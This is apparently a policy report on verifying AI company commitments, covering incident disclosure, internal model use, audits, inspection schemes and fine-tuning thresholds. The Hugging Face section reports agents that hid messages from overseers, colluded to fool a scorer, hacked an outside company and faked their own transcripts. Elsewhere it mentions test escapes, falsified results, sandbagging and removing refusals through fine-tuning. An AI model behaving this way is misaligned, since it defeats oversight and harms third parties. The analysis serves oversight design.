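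The index's average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline, because 55 of the 100 items were new and Wan and colleagues made some of the older ones stricter. The number of companies willing to fill in a report also fell, from 14 to 7, which is a clearer sign of decline. One that declined said its team was too busy. The index measures how much companies publish, not whether it is true, so it can't show whether they keep their other promises. But it shows that voluntary disclosure can shrink quickly, which is a good reason to make the first disclosures in a sequence compulsory.

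### The incident channel between the United States and China

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time.

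On September 20, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed. He said the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi met a few days later. Lee and Hedlin call the channel the most concrete outcome of that summit, but describe it only as an "apparent" agreement.

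The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Much of what the public knows about both the channel and the military understanding therefore comes from one official's spoken remarks, which later officials on either side could interpret differently.

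An earlier meeting on AI between the US and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little, and accounts differ on why. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society says the American delegates, too, were generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's.

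They want the new dialogue to stay a regular exchange of safety methods, with no bargaining over limits. An incident channel fits this approach. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that such a channel would not require the two sides to trust each other first, and that agreed contacts and incident categories could help clarify early in a crisis what had happened. A government might otherwise mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

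An agreed channel can also fail when someone needs it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that the people involved know each other and the system works. It also recommends voluntary reporting, which makes the channel easier to agree on but means neither government could tell whether the other was withholding an incident.

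Lee and Hedlin's more basic objection is that companies in both countries don't yet give their governments the information the channel would need. No US federal law requires companies to report this information, so the US government can't pass it on. The main federal centre for testing AI models has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, so it might struggle to assess the reports it did receive. China's government has broad power over its technology companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records.

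The objection is largely right, although the federal government might also get reports from the states. SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's new office may share reports with other agencies. But the narrow definitions would exclude many incidents that another country would want to know about, including most escapes that end without injury. The United States should therefore require incident reports at home before it starts relying on the channel, or at least at the same time. Meanwhile, the two governments can agree on contacts and categories, since that requires no company data.

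The proposed channel also gives companies no role, as The Straits Times notes, although they hold the records of what their models did. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a plan by the think tank IAPS for a broader dialogue, would put industry representatives in working groups alongside technical officials.

### Drafting a disclosure that later steps can use

An early disclosure rule is more useful if inspectors can later test what companies declared under it. That depends on four details that are easy to include at the start.

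The first is a fixed format. Under California's law, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. This is a reasonable start, but two companies could still describe the same kind of event too differently for anyone to compare them. A better form would also include numbers, such as how often an agent left its permitted environment or reached an outside system without permission, with shared definitions of each. Companies should have to report these numbers even when they are zero, because a false zero is much harder to explain later than an omission, which a company can blame on misunderstanding the rule.

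A named executive should sign the form. None of the four items in the current reports identifies a responsible person, so blame for a false report can spread across the company. An executive who has to sign has a strong reason to ask questions before the report goes out. The requirement could also lead lawyers to make the wording vaguer, which is another argument for asking for numbers.

Companies should also have to keep the records behind each report. SB 53 makes developers keep any information they redact from published documents for five years, but it sets no similar rule for the logs behind an incident report. Retained logs would make lying riskier even while nobody can inspect them, because inspectors might gain access later. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of spotting a false report now, and inspectors who gain access three years later have a 50% chance of finding it in the logs.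 The overall chance of exposure is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%. The later inspection deters lying only if the penalty still applies after three years, and it comes too late to prevent harm in the meantime. Rival governments that aren't ready to show each other such records could exchange sealed copies to open later.

Finally, whoever receives the report needs a right to ask questions about it and get answers by a deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly empower it to demand the underlying data. The attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, and a routine right to ask questions could have brought answers much sooner. New York's new office is better placed because it can write rules that require more information after an incident.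 Between governments, written questions about a specific entry would reveal far less than an inspection, and a pattern of evasive answers would help inspectors decide where to go first.

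## Use of AI models inside the companies that build them

Officials can ask only about incidents they have heard of, and they may hear very little about a model its developer has not released. A company can finish training a model and let its own engineers use it for months before customers, rivals or regulators know it exists. During those months, the model can write the company's code, run its experiments and act on its networks.

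Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary sharply critical of the company. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead now at a Washington think tank, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that many people at AI companies have access to more advanced models than the public does and have seen things the public hasn't.

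The best evidence of what such models do comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Tech Trenches, their main finding was that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. By the company's own index, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. METR warns that the evidence from staff is very hard to interpret, and that most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, not working alone. Even at the bottom of the range, progress that used to take thirteen months takes ten, and nobody could have detected that change from satellite images or power bills.

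### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, using several models, including an unreleased one it calls its "highly-persistent internal model".

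Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. A fault in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

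Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag by the wrong route. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check. Instead of just submitting the flags, hundreds of agents began a joint effort to fool the scorer, with one agent giving out roughly a tenth of all the assignments. On July 11 the effort turned into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

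These agents were test subjects and weren't doing any work for OpenAI. A rule on internal deployment that covered only staff using a model for company business would have missed them, so the definition needs to include tests in which a model can reach a network.

A second problem is that the agents did extensive research on how to edit or fake the transcripts of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, by making one command appear in the record as another. METR saw this only on a small scale, but most proposals for checking internal use depend on somebody reading logs. An inspector will therefore want at least some logs that the model cannot alter, such as network traffic recorded on a separate machine.

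This incident had a victim outside the company. If the agents had stopped at the message board, outsiders would have had no independent evidence of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by big developers' agents, including escapes from tests and falsified results. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment. Both figures are probably too low, since they exclude cases that went unnoticed or unreported.

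### Where the law starts

Most rules on frontier models take effect when a company offers the model to others. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires a public transparency report only at release, but a large developer's published safety framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company or releasing it.

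Developers normally send California confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, though the law lets them set another "reasonable schedule". The summaries cover whatever assessments the developer has made, so a company that did little assessment would have little to report.

Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the White House reviewed its voluntary 30-day testing window with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. The window's timing depends on when a model is released. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the window opens after three months. The government gets no testing window for a model that is never released.

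Lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act covers internal use. Its duties on general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the European market. An explanatory recital in the Act exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an AI research assistant fits this description, but a regulator could answer that a model which writes the code for a product on sale is essential to that product. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and a company could cite that exclusion for much of its researchers' work.

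China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Its 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Version 3.0 of the country's AI safety governance framework recommends more, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals directly with these hidden practices. It sets out four layers of controls:

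1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

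The auditor is the only outsider who sees a company's practices, and the auditor reports to the board. The accord does not require the company to show the findings to a government, a competitor or the public, so a rival state or a citizen can see no more of its internal use of AI models than before.

Connor Martin used to help negotiate agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations), Martin applies the same test to the accord and finds that it fails. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. Martin argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company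 had broken such a promise. The signatories used "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

The companies promise in the accord's closing sentence that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This promise has almost no measurable content, since the accord sets no deadlines and names no auditors. As Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, so a company could hire two auditors for a week each year and truthfully report that it had complied.

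Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mehta identifies one legal way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC would first have to find out that the company had broken its promise. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, another critical commentary, reports that the agency was already investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclose incidents and contain their agents, and that it planned to compel executives to testify. If so, the FTC could learn more about internal use from that investigation than the accord will reveal.

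The signatories defend the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. Mehta thinks the companies have an incentive to follow through, because people who distrust AI won't use it, and adds that many of the companies' employees are truly worried. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* defends outside audits on the grounds that banks and manufacturers already accept that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls, and that a detailed government rulebook could soon be out of date.

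AI Central objects that every signatory already ran all four layers. If that's true, the accord changed nothing immediately, though it might embarrass a company that later dropped a layer. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, who signed, welcomes the accord but argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

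A small amendment requiring each company to send its auditor's report to a federal agency by a fixed date would help a good deal. Officials could then at least tell whether the third layer existed and how much the auditor had examined.

### Five ways of looking inside

Outsiders can get at internal use by several methods, which the table lists from the least access to the most.

| Method | What it reveals | Who learns it | Secrets at risk |
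|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | The company's own account of how it uses its models | A regulator or the public | Few, because the company chooses the words |
| Protected whistleblowers | Problems that managers left out or never heard about | A regulator, sometimes the press | Whatever the employee knows, though a confidential channel limits the spread |
| Outside audits | Whether the records for a set period match the company's account | The auditor, and readers of any published report | The logs and transcripts that the company hands over |
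| Embedded evaluators | Everyday practice, including how staff apply the rules | The evaluator's organisation; others see edited findings | Research methods, plans and unreleased models |
| Inspectors throughout the laboratory | Nearly all the work, down to single experiments | A government, possibly a rival one | Nearly everything, including knowledge useful for sabotage |

Periodic reports are informative when the company wants them to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has found the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but he can't think of requirements for such a report that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic already keeps one framework written to comply with SB 53 and a separate one of its own. There may be innocent reasons for having two, but an official who reads only the SB 53 framework learns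 less about how the company makes decisions.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a report leaves out if they can speak without losing their jobs. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that protections for AI whistleblowers could win very large majorities in both houses of Congress.

Auditors and evaluators need staff to speak freely too, because they learn a great deal from conversations. If employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, many will say nothing. Before admitting outsiders, a company could list the subjects staff may discuss with them and promise not to punish anyone for discussing those subjects.

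**Outside audits** test a company's account against its records. The best recent example is METR's work on the July attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as their 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so readers could compare two separately written accounts.

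OpenAI also chose which dates and questions the investigators could cover. It left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could redact anything that wasn't already public. It let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company had used more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what METR flags in the report.

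METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the influence. But any auditor who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, and a legal right of entry would remove most of it. METR now wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, which goes well beyond reading transcripts.

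Embedded evaluators can check a company's practices before an incident occurs. In Amodei's plan, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises it, they check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman has promised OpenAI will accept embedded evaluators too.

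In practice, evaluators have had less access than promised. Mowshowitz thinks neither company is giving them the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the speed-up, so outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence. That may be tolerable for the public, but a regulator shouldn't have to accept it. A law could require the company to let officials read the unredacted version on its premises.

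**Inspectors throughout the laboratory** are the most intrusive option. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. They could also use AI agents to search this material for possible violations.

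The proposal relies on monitoring that companies already do for themselves. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of every experiment, so giving inspectors access could be as simple as granting read permission. Inspectors could then identify the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. They could also enforce a limit on how long AI agents work without supervision. This requires no new technology, contrary to the common claim that rules on internal use must wait years for better tools.

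The obvious objection is that each government would learn its rival's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that it can learn most of them already, because staff move between companies and publish research, spies can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get into networks. The deal inequality used earlier to rate commitments can test this reply. In that invented example, reading code and logs had a total cost of 37, including 35 for exposed secrets, against a benefit of 30. But a party should count only the secrets its rival wouldn't have obtained anyway. If spies would have stolen more than a fifth of them regardless, the cost of exposure drops below 28 and the deal becomes worthwhile.

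Choussat and Khoja's argument is stronger than it first looks because they don't need to show that AI companies have no secrets left, but it has two weak points. First, theft yields incomplete and delayed information, while an inspector could read results the same day. Second, an inspector who learns how a laboratory's network is laid out could help somebody sabotage it, which is a separate risk from losing trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja list sabotage of training runs among the ways to slow a rival that refuses inspection.

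The comparison with nuclear inspections is also too generous. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads without learning how to build them, but reading an AI company's work logs could teach a rival how to train a better model. Choussat and Khoja expect governments to accept laboratory-wide inspection only after a serious scare. It would also mean giving up secrecy that other supporters of a slowdown want to protect. Amodei, for one, wants to keep American model weights and algorithms away from China.

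### A 14-day wait, worked through

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing future models, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The commitment is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei also wants a law that would make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days.

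The promise sounds precise, but a company could break it, or get around it, in several ways.

| What the promise depends on | What a breach could look like | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| When training ends | Engineers use a nearly finished version before the 14 days start | Time stamps on saved versions of the model |
| Which models count | Managers label a much stronger model a minor update | Internal test scores, compared with the previous model's |
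| Who uses the model | A capabilities team runs jobs on it on day five | Access logs from the servers that run it |
| What the work is for | A "safety" project improves the training method for the next model | The instructions, code and results of exempt jobs |
| What happens to its output | An older model, still in use for research, learns from text that the new one wrote | Records of where training data came from |

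The first two rows depend on definitions, which Anthropic could settle by counting the 14 days from the last saved version of the model, banning any earlier use for research, and setting a test score above which a model counts as new. The access logs in the third row are the strongest evidence, because a server can automatically record which account used which model and when.

Most of the doubt concerns the exemption. If an engineer uses the new model to find out why training runs crash, that work could make the next model safer, and it will almost certainly make it cheaper to build. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay doesn't describe anyone checking compliance with the 14-day period or publishing a log. The essay does suggest that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt.

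An evaluator could read a random sample of the exempt jobs instead of all of them. If 1% of the jobs were disguised capabilities research, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising a disguised job is harder, but even if the evaluator managed it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would be about 78%, which is still enough to worry a manager considering cheating.

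Anthropic could also make the evaluator's job easier by blocking access to the new model for 14 days, except for a list of named safety staff. The evaluator could then settle the main question, who had access, by checking a log, and concentrate on what a few dozen people did with the model. A technical block is also harder to forget than a written rule. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a coding agent that twice ignored an instruction written in capital letters.

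Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the only outsiders who could see these records now, and only if their access includes the relevant logs. California's officials would have to rely on the company's summaries. If a model finished training just after the company submitted a quarterly summary, the next one would arrive about 11 weeks after the 14 days had ended. The public can see only an announcement and, later, a product, and a foreign government would need espionage to see more.

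There is slightly more public evidence of the related delay to Anthropic's next training run. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Outsiders can't confirm either date. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed company could treat the waiting period the same way, by reporting in its regular filings when each model finished training and when capabilities research with it began. Investors couldn't check the dates, but the legal risk would give the company a reason to report them accurately.

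Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did. A company that waits 14 days before using it does research in that time that the new model would have let it finish in 11.7 days, so it loses 2.3 days of progress. On the same assumption, it loses 10 days of progress by waiting 60 days and 15 by waiting 90. The longer waits slow self-improvement more, and for the same reason they give a company four to six times as much to gain by cheating. The legal version would therefore need much better checks or heavier penalties than the voluntary one.

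*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines a speed limit with compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. InfoCom reports that the package would also let the authorities block the training or use of a model in certain conditions. There is no bill yet. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, a draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

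Others think the wait is too short to matter. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told reporters that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Based on the figures above, that criticism is fair for the 14-day wait but weaker for the 90-day one. Anthropic calls its version an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. A wait that sets research back by only about two days can show whether the logs, the exemption and the evaluators' access work before a law makes the wait long enough to be worth evading.

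## Fine-tuning and other changes after training

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when a model finishes training, but most models keep changing after that. The developer trains them further, customers connect them to new tools, and rivals copy their capabilities. A model that passed its safety tests in March may behave differently in June under the same name, so a commitment about a model has to specify which version it covers.

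### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using a fairly small set of examples. It can take little computing power because the model already gained its knowledge in the main training run, and the examples mostly change how it uses that knowledge. A few thousand sample conversations can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop refusing them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a computer can score, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can add new skills. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the gains in its flagship models came only from later training. A rule that applied only to new base models would not have covered any of those gains.

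Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs until it has similar abilities, as the law firm Skadden explains in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Training the smaller model takes much less compute because it builds on what the larger one has already learned. A rival can do this with enough of the larger model's answers, without access to its weights.

Developers can also change what a model does without any training, by giving it a web browser, a memory that lasts between sessions, or more time on each problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an agent's abilities depend as much on this surrounding software as on the model. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 in a system that generates many answers and picks the best. Adding tools doesn't change the weights, so an inspector who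 compares them will find no difference.

### A job that takes three days

Suppose a developer makes a change that takes 10^22 FLOP. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform 4 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they finish in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. They draw about 100 kilowatts. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the job costs about $14,000.

At a site with 100,000 such chips, the job would use 0.1% of them for three days, or about 0.0008% of the site's work in a year. Inspectors who reran random slices of the site's log would need to check about 380,000 slices for a 95% chance of finding the job, a hundred times as many as they would need to find a run of 10^24 FLOP.

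A fine-tuning job would also be hard to distinguish from the company's other workloads, which include many short experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most R&D compute at the companies it studied goes to work other than final training runs.

### Training that is too big to hide

Training an existing model further now sometimes takes more compute than the original training run. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an existing base model and used more compute than the base model's pretraining had. It built a later model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor puts its additional training at 85% of the total compute, or 5.7 times what went into the base.

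These are the company's own figures, and it has a reason to stress its contribution because it was criticised for not crediting Moonshot when it launched Composer 2. But the extra training evidently improved the model a lot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on one independent index of coding agents and first on a difficult programming test.

An outsider could use chip registers and usage logs to detect a run of this size about as well as they could detect pretraining. If the base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3, the added training would come to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 5–20% of their top speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At 10% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 330 days for the added training.

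Showing inspectors what the chips are being used for may be harder. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests. One cluster can generate the attempts while another updates the weights. A developer could therefore prove that a cluster never updates weights while still using it for a training run, unless inspectors also check where the cluster's output goes.

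The balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning may change again. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers turned to reinforcement learning after years of scaling up pretraining, but SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. Rules should therefore count all the compute used to train a model, regardless of stage.

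### One third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class.

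The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a bigger model. With a fixed limit, people modifying large models would cross it sooner for the same kind of change. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the criterion yet. If Cursor's figures are right, Composer 2 exceeded it about ninefold in March 2026.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier who crosses the limit has to document only the change and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission has so far relied mainly on technical discussions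 with companies.

California has no separate rule for those who modify existing models, but it counts later training towards its 10^26 threshold, and New York now does the same. A model can therefore cross the threshold through later training alone (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

The table tests both approaches on two changes to open models. The figures for the original training are assumptions.

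| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A firm spends 10^22 FLOP removing the refusals from a model that took 5 × 10^25 | Cursor adds 5.7 times the original compute to a model that took 5 × 10^24 |
| Share of original compute | 0.02% | 570% |
| European Union | The firm is not a provider | Cursor is the provider, and the total of 3.3 × 10^25 also brings systemic-risk duties |
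| California and New York | No duties | No duties, because the total is below 10^26 |

The European rule covers only the large change, and the American laws cover neither. The small change may well be more dangerous, but a measure based on compute misses it because removing a safeguard takes little training. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant, so it could still act on a small one, but somebody would have to bring the change to its attention.

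Developers who modify their own models face somewhat stricter rules. The Commission treats their later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they must keep assessing the model's risks throughout it. California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but the text archived by AGORA lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

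Both systems have gaps that a few companies working in sequence could use, even by accident. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25, the total exceeds California's threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used that much compute on the model, and neither company seems to qualify. In Europe, three companies in turn could each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, together more than doubling the original compute without any of them crossing the one-third limit.

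California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning the largest models. That would have helped with large changes, but the three-day job used 3,000 times less compute than the threshold.

### Registers, proofs and new tests

A register of approved versions is the simplest way to track changes. For each version, the developer files a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so a regulator can recognise a version without holding a copy of it. Harack and colleagues include model registers and fingerprint checks among the possible tools for verifying agreements.

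A public register would have prevented some confusion about Composer 2. Outsiders learned that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only because a developer found an internal label in data that Cursor's servers returned (Particle.news, *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's confirmation.

A new fingerprint shows only that something has changed. A harmless improvement in a model's Korean and the removal of all its refusals would both produce one, so each entry needs a description of the change and fresh test results. The entry should also list the tools the model can use and how long it may work unsupervised, since changing these doesn't affect the fingerprint.

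The next step is to prove that particular chips are running a registered version. A device on the network cable records what enters and leaves the servers. Inspectors then use the registered model to rerun a random sample of that traffic on a trusted machine. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests using such methods to show that a model doing research inside a company is the one that passed its tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

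Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot of this on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have a commercial interest in this market, so the published failures will be the most useful evidence. One rack is also far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips. For whole sites, Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that uses special-purpose devices in each data centre and a shared facility, checked by both sides, where tests can run without exposing private data.

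Checking a model's identity has a big advantage over looking for forbidden fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may last three days, but a company that wants to benefit from the new version has to run it for months, often on many chips. Inspectors who missed the training would get repeated chances to catch the altered model in use. Those repeated chances don't help if someone needs the model only once, for example to plan an attack, or runs it on chips the inspectors don't know about.

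A regulator can keep the register and demand tests, and an embedded evaluator can compare the register's entries with the company's training records. A rival state can't rely on either the regulator or the evaluator, so it would need the network devices or something similar.

Testing every version in depth would be slow, so companies could run a short automatic set of tests on each one and a full set when the results shift or the change is large. A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Harack and colleagues list this problem, called sandbagging, among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

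### Duties for hosts

Companies that host models are in a good position to notice changes to them, because customers run the models on the hosts' computers. Moonshot said that Cursor trained and ran Composer 2 on the platform of a third company, Fireworks AI. Fireworks presumably has records of how long the training took and which versions ran afterwards.

Under the European guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is the provider and has the main duties. A modest extra duty would require hosts to keep records of large training jobs and check the fingerprint of any powerful model before serving it. Hosts could also keep their own safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its answers. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in controls but that controls on the platform can survive.

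Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. One person assigned these ratings, and a second who checked seven of them agreed on five, so the exact count matters less than the difference between cooperative and hostile hosts. Hosts would also find small users much harder to check than the few large customers who rent whole training clusters, because hosts handle huge numbers of short requests.

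### Why released weights escape an agreement

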